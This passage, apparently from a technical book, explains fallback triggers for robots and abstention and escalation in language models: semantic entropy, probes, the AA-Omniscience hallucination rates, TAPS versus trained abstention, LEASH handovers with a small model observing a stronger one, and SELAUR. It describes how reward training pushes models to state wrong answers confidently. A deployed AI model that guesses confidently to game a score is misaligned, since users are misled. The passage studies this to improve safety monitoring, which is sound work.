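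The wax keeps heating for a while after the pan leaves the plate, so the last safe moment to lift the pan comes before the wax reaches its limit. Suppose the wax is 10°C below the limit, warms by 2°C a second on the plate, and warms by another 5°C after the pan is lifted. Lifting the pan within two seconds keeps the wax at least 1°C below the limit. After three seconds the wax is still 4°C below the limit, but lifting the pan will no longer prevent overheating.

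In a system that acts over time, the trigger must estimate whether the fallback would still work after the next action. Kim and colleagues trained a network to predict the smallest safety margin that would result if the robot took a given action and then behaved as safely as possible. The fallback controller takes over if that margin is too small. They trained both the network and the fallback controller in the same world model.

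The robot lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials with an infrared camera, but in only three with an ordinary camera. In the other 17, the fallback controller left the pan on the hotplate because its world model had not learned that lifting prevents overheating. The trigger and the fallback both came from the same faulty model, so the fallback could not make up for the trigger's errors.

Kim and colleagues then trained a model that received only ordinary images but had to predict infrared ones as well. Its fallback lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The robot still could not see how close an emergency was, however, and it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures.

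A fallback can also become unavailable while the system is running. A car that can stop safely on an empty street may not be able to in a tunnel, and remote help can become too slow, as it did for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. A trigger calibrated when the fallback was available would then fire too late, because the system has to act while another safe option remains.

### Handing control back

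After a fallback, the system may return control to the learned policy. If the same threshold is used for switching in both directions, the two controllers can alternate rapidly. For example, with a threshold of 0.24, the policy may tilt a bottle until the predicted chance of a spill reaches 0.24. If the fallback then tilts it back to 0.23, the policy takes over again and repeats the movement. Keeping the fallback in control until the chance falls below a second, lower threshold, such as 0.10, prevents small changes around 0.24 from causing repeated switches.

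The second threshold does not help if the policy repeats the same mistake from a safer position. Kim and colleagues ended each pouring trial at the first fallback, so their results don't show how often this would happen. The scripted recovery in *RESCUE* returned control to the policy after 20 or 30 steps. It made more failures recoverable in the case described above, but fewer in some other conditions.

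The monitor's guarantee also no longer applies after the fallback returns control, because the successful runs used for calibration contained no interventions. A robot that has just backed away from a dropped block, for example, is in a position that few of those runs included. The monitor's scores may be high because the position is unusual, which would immediately trigger another fallback, or low for reasons that calibration did not test. To set a threshold for this stage, engineers need calibration runs in which the fallback has already acted and returned control.

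## Abstention and escalation in language models

FIPER compares a robot's proposed movements by checking which parts of space they pass through. A language model's answers are harder to compare, because two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing, and two that differ by one word can contradict each other. An uncertainty score used to decide when a language model should abstain or hand over therefore needs to reflect what an answer means, not only how it is worded.

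### What a token probability measures

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. Here are invented figures for the question "What is the capital of Australia?":

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.35 |
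| "It is Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.15 |
| "Sydney" | 0.30 |

The most likely wording has a probability of 0.35, but the probabilities of the three wordings that mean Canberra add up to 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would abstain if it used the probability of the most likely wording and answer if it used the sum.

The product of the token probabilities also falls as an answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, even if both answers say the same thing. Engineers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities to remove this effect, but the average can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a surname, has 0.30, the average corresponds to 0.88 per token.

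Even the total probability of a meaning may not match how often that meaning is right. A model first learns to predict text, so it can give a high probability to a mistake that many people write down. Later training with rewards can distort the probabilities further. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, three possible answers to a question have 40%, 35% and 25% chances of being right, and that training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Choosing each answer in proportion to its chance would give an average reward of 0.345, while always choosing the first would give 0.40. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1, although it is wrong 60% of the time.

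### Scores for written answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared four scores on three sets of factual questions, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The simplest score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. On average, 59% of the answers withheld using this score were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy.

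Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The system puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second model then groups answers that imply each other, and the score is the entropy of the groups. Five answers to "Who designed Canberra?" might be:

| Sample | Answer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walter Burley Griffin | Griffin |
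| 2 | It was Burley Griffin | Griffin |
| 3 | Edwin Lutyens | Lutyens |
| 4 | The architect W. B. Griffin | Griffin |
| 5 | Sir Edwin Lutyens | Lutyens |

The groups have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits.

Without the grouping, five differently worded answers would give an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, even if they all meant Griffin. Grouping would reduce the entropy to zero in that case.

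Five samples can produce only seven different values of this score, because five answers can be divided into groups by size in seven ways. Many questions will score zero, meaning all five answers agree, and no threshold can separate the wrong answers among them from the right ones. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time, all five samples will agree on it in 33% of cases. Sampling also multiplies the amount of text the model has to generate.

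Another approach is to ask the model about its own answer. In P(True), the system shows the model a question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Zhang and colleagues found that this ranked answers better than the average log-probability. They did not test stated confidence, where the model writes a figure such as "90% sure". Stated confidence works even when a company gives access only to a model's text, but the figure is itself generated text and may not match the share of right answers unless the model is trained to make it match. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) decided against using stated confidence in *LEASH*, a paper on agents that operate computers, citing earlier work that found it unreliable during long tasks.

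A probe is an error predictor of the kind described earlier. Its input is a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model's layers compute as it writes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the original models, probes and semantic entropy performed about equally well. At one set of matched coverages, the average selective risk was 31.5% with probes and 31.3% with semantic entropy. Because a trained probe adds almost no computation, it is a better choice than semantic entropy for a system that answers many questions, provided the system's engineers can access the model's activations.

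### When a guess pays

Whichever score a system uses, the threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose *k* points and an abstention earn nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if confidence is above |
|---|---|
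| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

This is Chow's rule with losses measured relative to a right answer, so abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + *k*. If wrong answers carry no penalty (*k* = 0), even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argued that benchmarks that reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. The company launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that subtracts points for wrong answers. It reported that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one.

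### What the AA-Omniscience rates measure

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current version of the benchmark, which asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

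The leading models differ widely in their hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October, reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. These figures are for the models at high or maximum effort, a setting that controls how much they reason before answering.

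A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were wrong. It means that out of every 100 questions it failed to get right, it answered 59 wrongly, and declined or partly answered the other 41. The selective risk, the share of answers that are wrong, is a different number. For four models it follows approximately from the published figures, ignoring partial answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
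|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but a lower selective risk, because it answers more questions correctly. It also has the highest net score of any model, 67. That score subtracts 1 point for each error, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. If each error subtracted 9 points, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 and Gemini 4 Argon about 30. The better model therefore depends on how harmful an error would be, which differs between a user looking for trivia and a doctor looking up a dose.

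A model can also have a low hallucination rate without being knowledgeable, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, at 8%. The rate also varies with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Developers can lower the rate without making a model less knowledgeable. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

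These rates don't establish whether Gemini 4 Argon is better than Fable 5.2 at recognising its own mistakes or only more reluctant to answer. Fable 5.2 might make just as few errors if it answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Testing this would require comparing the models at the same coverage.

### Training a model to abstain

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of getting a model to abstain. Engineers can put a selector after the model, which withholds the answer if a confidence score falls below a threshold. Or they can train the model to write "I don't know" itself, so that it learns when to abstain along with how to answer. The study tested three methods of the second type. R-Tuning trains on examples in which "I don't know" replaces the answer to questions the model previously got wrong. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 for a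 right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. UCPO varies the reward for abstaining during training.

A trained model has one coverage, while a selector can be set to any. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted each selector's threshold until it answered the same share of questions as the trained model. At first, TruthRL did better than selectors placed on the model it had started from. They then split the selective risk into parts to find out why:

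selective risk = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐ − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_d.

Here *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and *c* is the coverage. *G*ₐ is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*_d is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. A selector withholds 300 of its answers, 250 of them wrong, which leaves 150 errors among 700 answers, a risk of 21%. A trained model also declines 300 questions, and the original model would have got 250 of those wrong. But training has also corrected 50 of the other answers, which leaves 100 errors and a risk of 14%. The two are equally good at choosing what to withhold, so the trained model's lower risk comes entirely from better answers.

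Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have answered 84.3% incorrectly. For questions declined by a selector using semantic entropy, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL also gained an average of 5.1 percentage points from better answers, while the selector had no such gain because it doesn't change the answers.

#### Accuracy first, selection afterwards

If training to abstain helps mainly by improving the answers, engineers could train for accuracy alone and leave abstention to a selector. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". First, reinforcement learning rewards the model with 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", so the model learns to answer every question as well as it can. The selector then scores each answer and releases only those that meet a threshold.

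The table gives the selective risk averaged over the three models and three question sets. Both kinds of selector use a probe as the score.

| Coverage matched to | Model trained to abstain | Selector on original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a selector on a model that had received no extra training. TruthRL did much better than either. Zhang and colleagues trained it with three rewards for abstaining, and over all 27 comparisons TAPS had a lower risk in 17, by 1.5 percentage points on average. Nine of those 17 were on Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. On the other two models, TAPS had a lower risk in 8 of 18 comparisons, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The evidence that TAPS beats TruthRL therefore depends on a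 single model, but the results are enough to show that the two methods perform about equally well.

TAPS has a clearer advantage in control. On TriviaQA quiz questions, raising the threshold for one trained copy of Qwen3-8B, with semantic entropy as the score, reduced coverage from 79% to 46% and selective risk from 16% to 2%. TruthRL offers no such adjustment after training, and changing the reward beforehand had little effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and abstaining earns *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct, *p*, is above (1 + *a*)/2. The three rewards for abstaining were 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the models should have required a confidence of 75%, 50% and 25%, respectively. On the same quiz questions, they answered 77%, 78% and 79%. For Llama-3.1-8B on another question set, coverage fell from 46% to 38% as the reward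 for abstaining decreased, although it should have risen.

A selector added to a model that already abstains can withhold more answers, but it cannot recover the ones the model declined to give.

The accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but on Llama-3.1-8B it often made average log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The earlier example with chances of 40%, 35% and 25% suggests that this happens because a model that always gives its best guess looks equally sure of everything. Zhang and colleagues' results don't establish that cause. Probes trained afresh on the new model's activations held up much better. An engineer who updates a model should therefore refit the score as well as reset the threshold.

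All of these models were small, and they answered questions with short factual answers without access to documents. It is not yet known whether the same division of labour works for larger models or for agents that search and use tools.

### Asking, searching or thinking longer

Saying "I don't know" is often a poor fallback when the system could find out. An assistant can search for documents, reason for longer, or ask the user a question, and the best choice depends on why it is uncertain. For example, suppose an assistant has two equally likely answers, so its semantic entropy is 1 bit, and the penalties are 10 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a search, and 2 for a question to the user. Searching can resolve only uncertainty about the facts, while asking the user can resolve only uncertainty about what they meant.

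| Reason for uncertainty | Answer now | Search | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two restaurants fit the request | 5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| The closing time is unknown | 5 | 0.5 | 7 |

The score is the same in both rows, so it can trigger a fallback but cannot choose one.

Language models have not been good at choosing how to resolve their own uncertainty. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 650 cases in which the obstacle was a missing document, an ambiguous question or the model's limited ability. The model had to decide whether to search, ask the user or reason step by step. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly in 55% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 49%. Always asking the user would have been correct in 38%.

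Most of the errors were unnecessary questions to the user. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of the cases that lacked a document and 20% of those beyond its ability. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 97%, 12% and 2%. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, the search returns documents about London, and the model asks whether the user means London. The model should search again, because the question is clear and the documents are wrong. Newer models may choose better, but an operator can test any model the same way with cases whose obstacle is known.

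Liu and colleagues suggest having the model write a follow-up question first, then using that question to decide what to do next. If the question has a factual answer, the system searches for it. If several answers would be reasonable, the system asks the user. If the follow-up only rephrases the original question, the model has probably not understood the problem and should reason for longer.

### Handing over to a stronger model

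An agent that operates a computer may take dozens of steps, and running the strongest model at every step is expensive. LEASH lets a small model act by default and hands the task to a stronger one, Claude Opus 5, when the small model seems likely to fail. Wang and colleagues tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software.

They first ran the small model alone on a set of reference tasks and saved its internal activations, once after it had taken in the task and again after each action. They labelled each set of activations according to whether the task or the current part of it succeeded. For a new input, the trigger score is

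(distance to the average success)² − (distance to the average failure)²,

using Mahalanobis distance. If the squared distances are 30 and 22, the score is 8, and the input resembles past failures more than past successes. The small model has already computed the activations, so scoring a step requires no extra pass through it.

Wang and colleagues use two thresholds, one for handing over a task before it starts and one for handing it over after an action. They set both from the share of tasks they were willing to hand over, much as a clinic sets a threshold from the number of cases its doctors can review. With 100 reference tasks and a target of 60%, they might hand over the 20 tasks with the highest starting scores. They would then set the second threshold so that the highest action score exceeds it in 40 of the remaining 80 tasks. As with the robot monitors, the calculation uses only each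 task's highest score.

| Small model | Success alone | Random handover | LEASH | Tasks handed over | LEASH's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 45% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | 64% | $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 43% | $0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.8% | 51% | $0.36 |

Opus 5 working alone succeeded on 72.9% of tasks at $0.51 each. LEASH with Qwen3.5 did about as well for 19% less money. The percentages are consistent with a test of 262 tasks, which would put LEASH ahead by two tasks. Handing over the same share of tasks at random was slightly cheaper than LEASH, but at equal cost, random handover with Qwen3.5 succeeded about 9 percentage points less often. This comparison, which the storage experiment described earlier lacked, shows that the score itself contributes to the result.

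The savings are limited partly because LEASH also uses Opus 5 as a manager, which divides each task into parts and checks them. With the manager but no handovers, a task already cost $0.14.

The score is far from a precise detector. Wang and colleagues compared it with the best of several scores based on token probabilities, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Small model | Stage | Token probabilities | Activations |
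|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 | Before starting | 0.575 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Before starting | 0.671 | 0.600 |
| Nemotron-3 | After an action | 0.488 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | After an action | 0.540 | 0.575 |

Activations were better in three of the four tests, but after an action neither type of score was much better than chance. More reference data would probably help. For Qwen3.5, increasing the reference tasks from 40 to 99 raised the AUROC of the starting score from 0.70 to 0.77.

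#### Watching the stronger model

Opus 5 can also make mistakes after a handover, and outside users cannot access its activations. LEASH therefore keeps the small model running as an observer. Every three steps, the small model works out what it would do next, and the system scores the small model's activations. If the score is high, the system discards Opus 5's next action and has it reconsider with more reasoning.

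Adding this observer to the version with Qwen3.5 raised success from 67.9% to 73.7%, about 15 more tasks, but it is doubtful that the interventions caused most of the gain. Successes rose by 5 on the 31 tasks where the observer intervened, and by 7 on the 137 tasks that went to Opus 5 without an intervention, where the observer had changed nothing. Ordinary variation between runs could explain gains of that size, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not isolate the effect of intervening.

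The score estimates the small model's chance of failure, not the benefit of handing the task to Opus 5, which is small when Opus 5 would probably fail too. As with radiologists, a better rule would need records of how the stronger model performs on the same tasks.

### Rewarding uncertainty during training

LEASH stops the small model when it is uncertain. *SELAUR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards agents for uncertainty during training. Its agents learned to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and to buy products in WebShop, a simulated shop. In ordinary training, a failed attempt gets no reward, so the agent learns little from it. SELAUR gives each step of a failed attempt a reward of up to 0.95, based on how uncertain the model was when it wrote that step.

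The uncertainty score combines the three measures introduced earlier for classifiers (entropy, top probability and margin), computed here from the token probabilities. In a failed attempt, steps with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 receive rewards of 0.19 and 0.76. The agent is therefore more likely to keep trying alternatives where it was uncertain than to repeat a confident mistake. Successful attempts keep their normal reward.

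With SELAUR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 76.6% of shopping tasks, compared with 67.6% under the best earlier method. The other gains were smaller. The same model improved from 88.3% to 89.1% on household tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 94.5% to 96.9% on household tasks and from 79.3% to 79.7% on shopping tasks. Late in training, the model's token entropy was higher under SELAUR than under versions that used fewer of the three measures, as expected of an exploration method.

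The effect of this on a fallback trigger based on the same token probabilities can only be inferred. If training raised every score by the same amount, the ranking would not change and engineers would only have to reset the threshold. The trigger might improve, because SELAUR rewards uncertainty only when an attempt fails, so an agent gets the most reward by being uncertain in situations where it is going to fail.

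The agent may also learn to hesitate on every task, including those it can do, because it does not know in advance which attempts will fail. Token entropy also includes harmless variation, such as a choice between two equally good search terms, and the reward does not distinguish this variation from real doubt. The simulated vehicle that explored by predicted noise had a similar problem and stayed in the fog. If training raised only the scores of successful attempts, engineers could raise the threshold to avoid extra false alarms, but the system would then miss more failures.

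An engineer could find out which of these happens by measuring how well the score separates successful attempts from failed ones, both before and after the training. The accuracy training in TAPS damaged several scores on one model even though it included no reward for uncertainty. A trigger that relies on token probabilities therefore needs this test after any reinforcement learning, especially when the training rewarded the quantity that the trigger measures.
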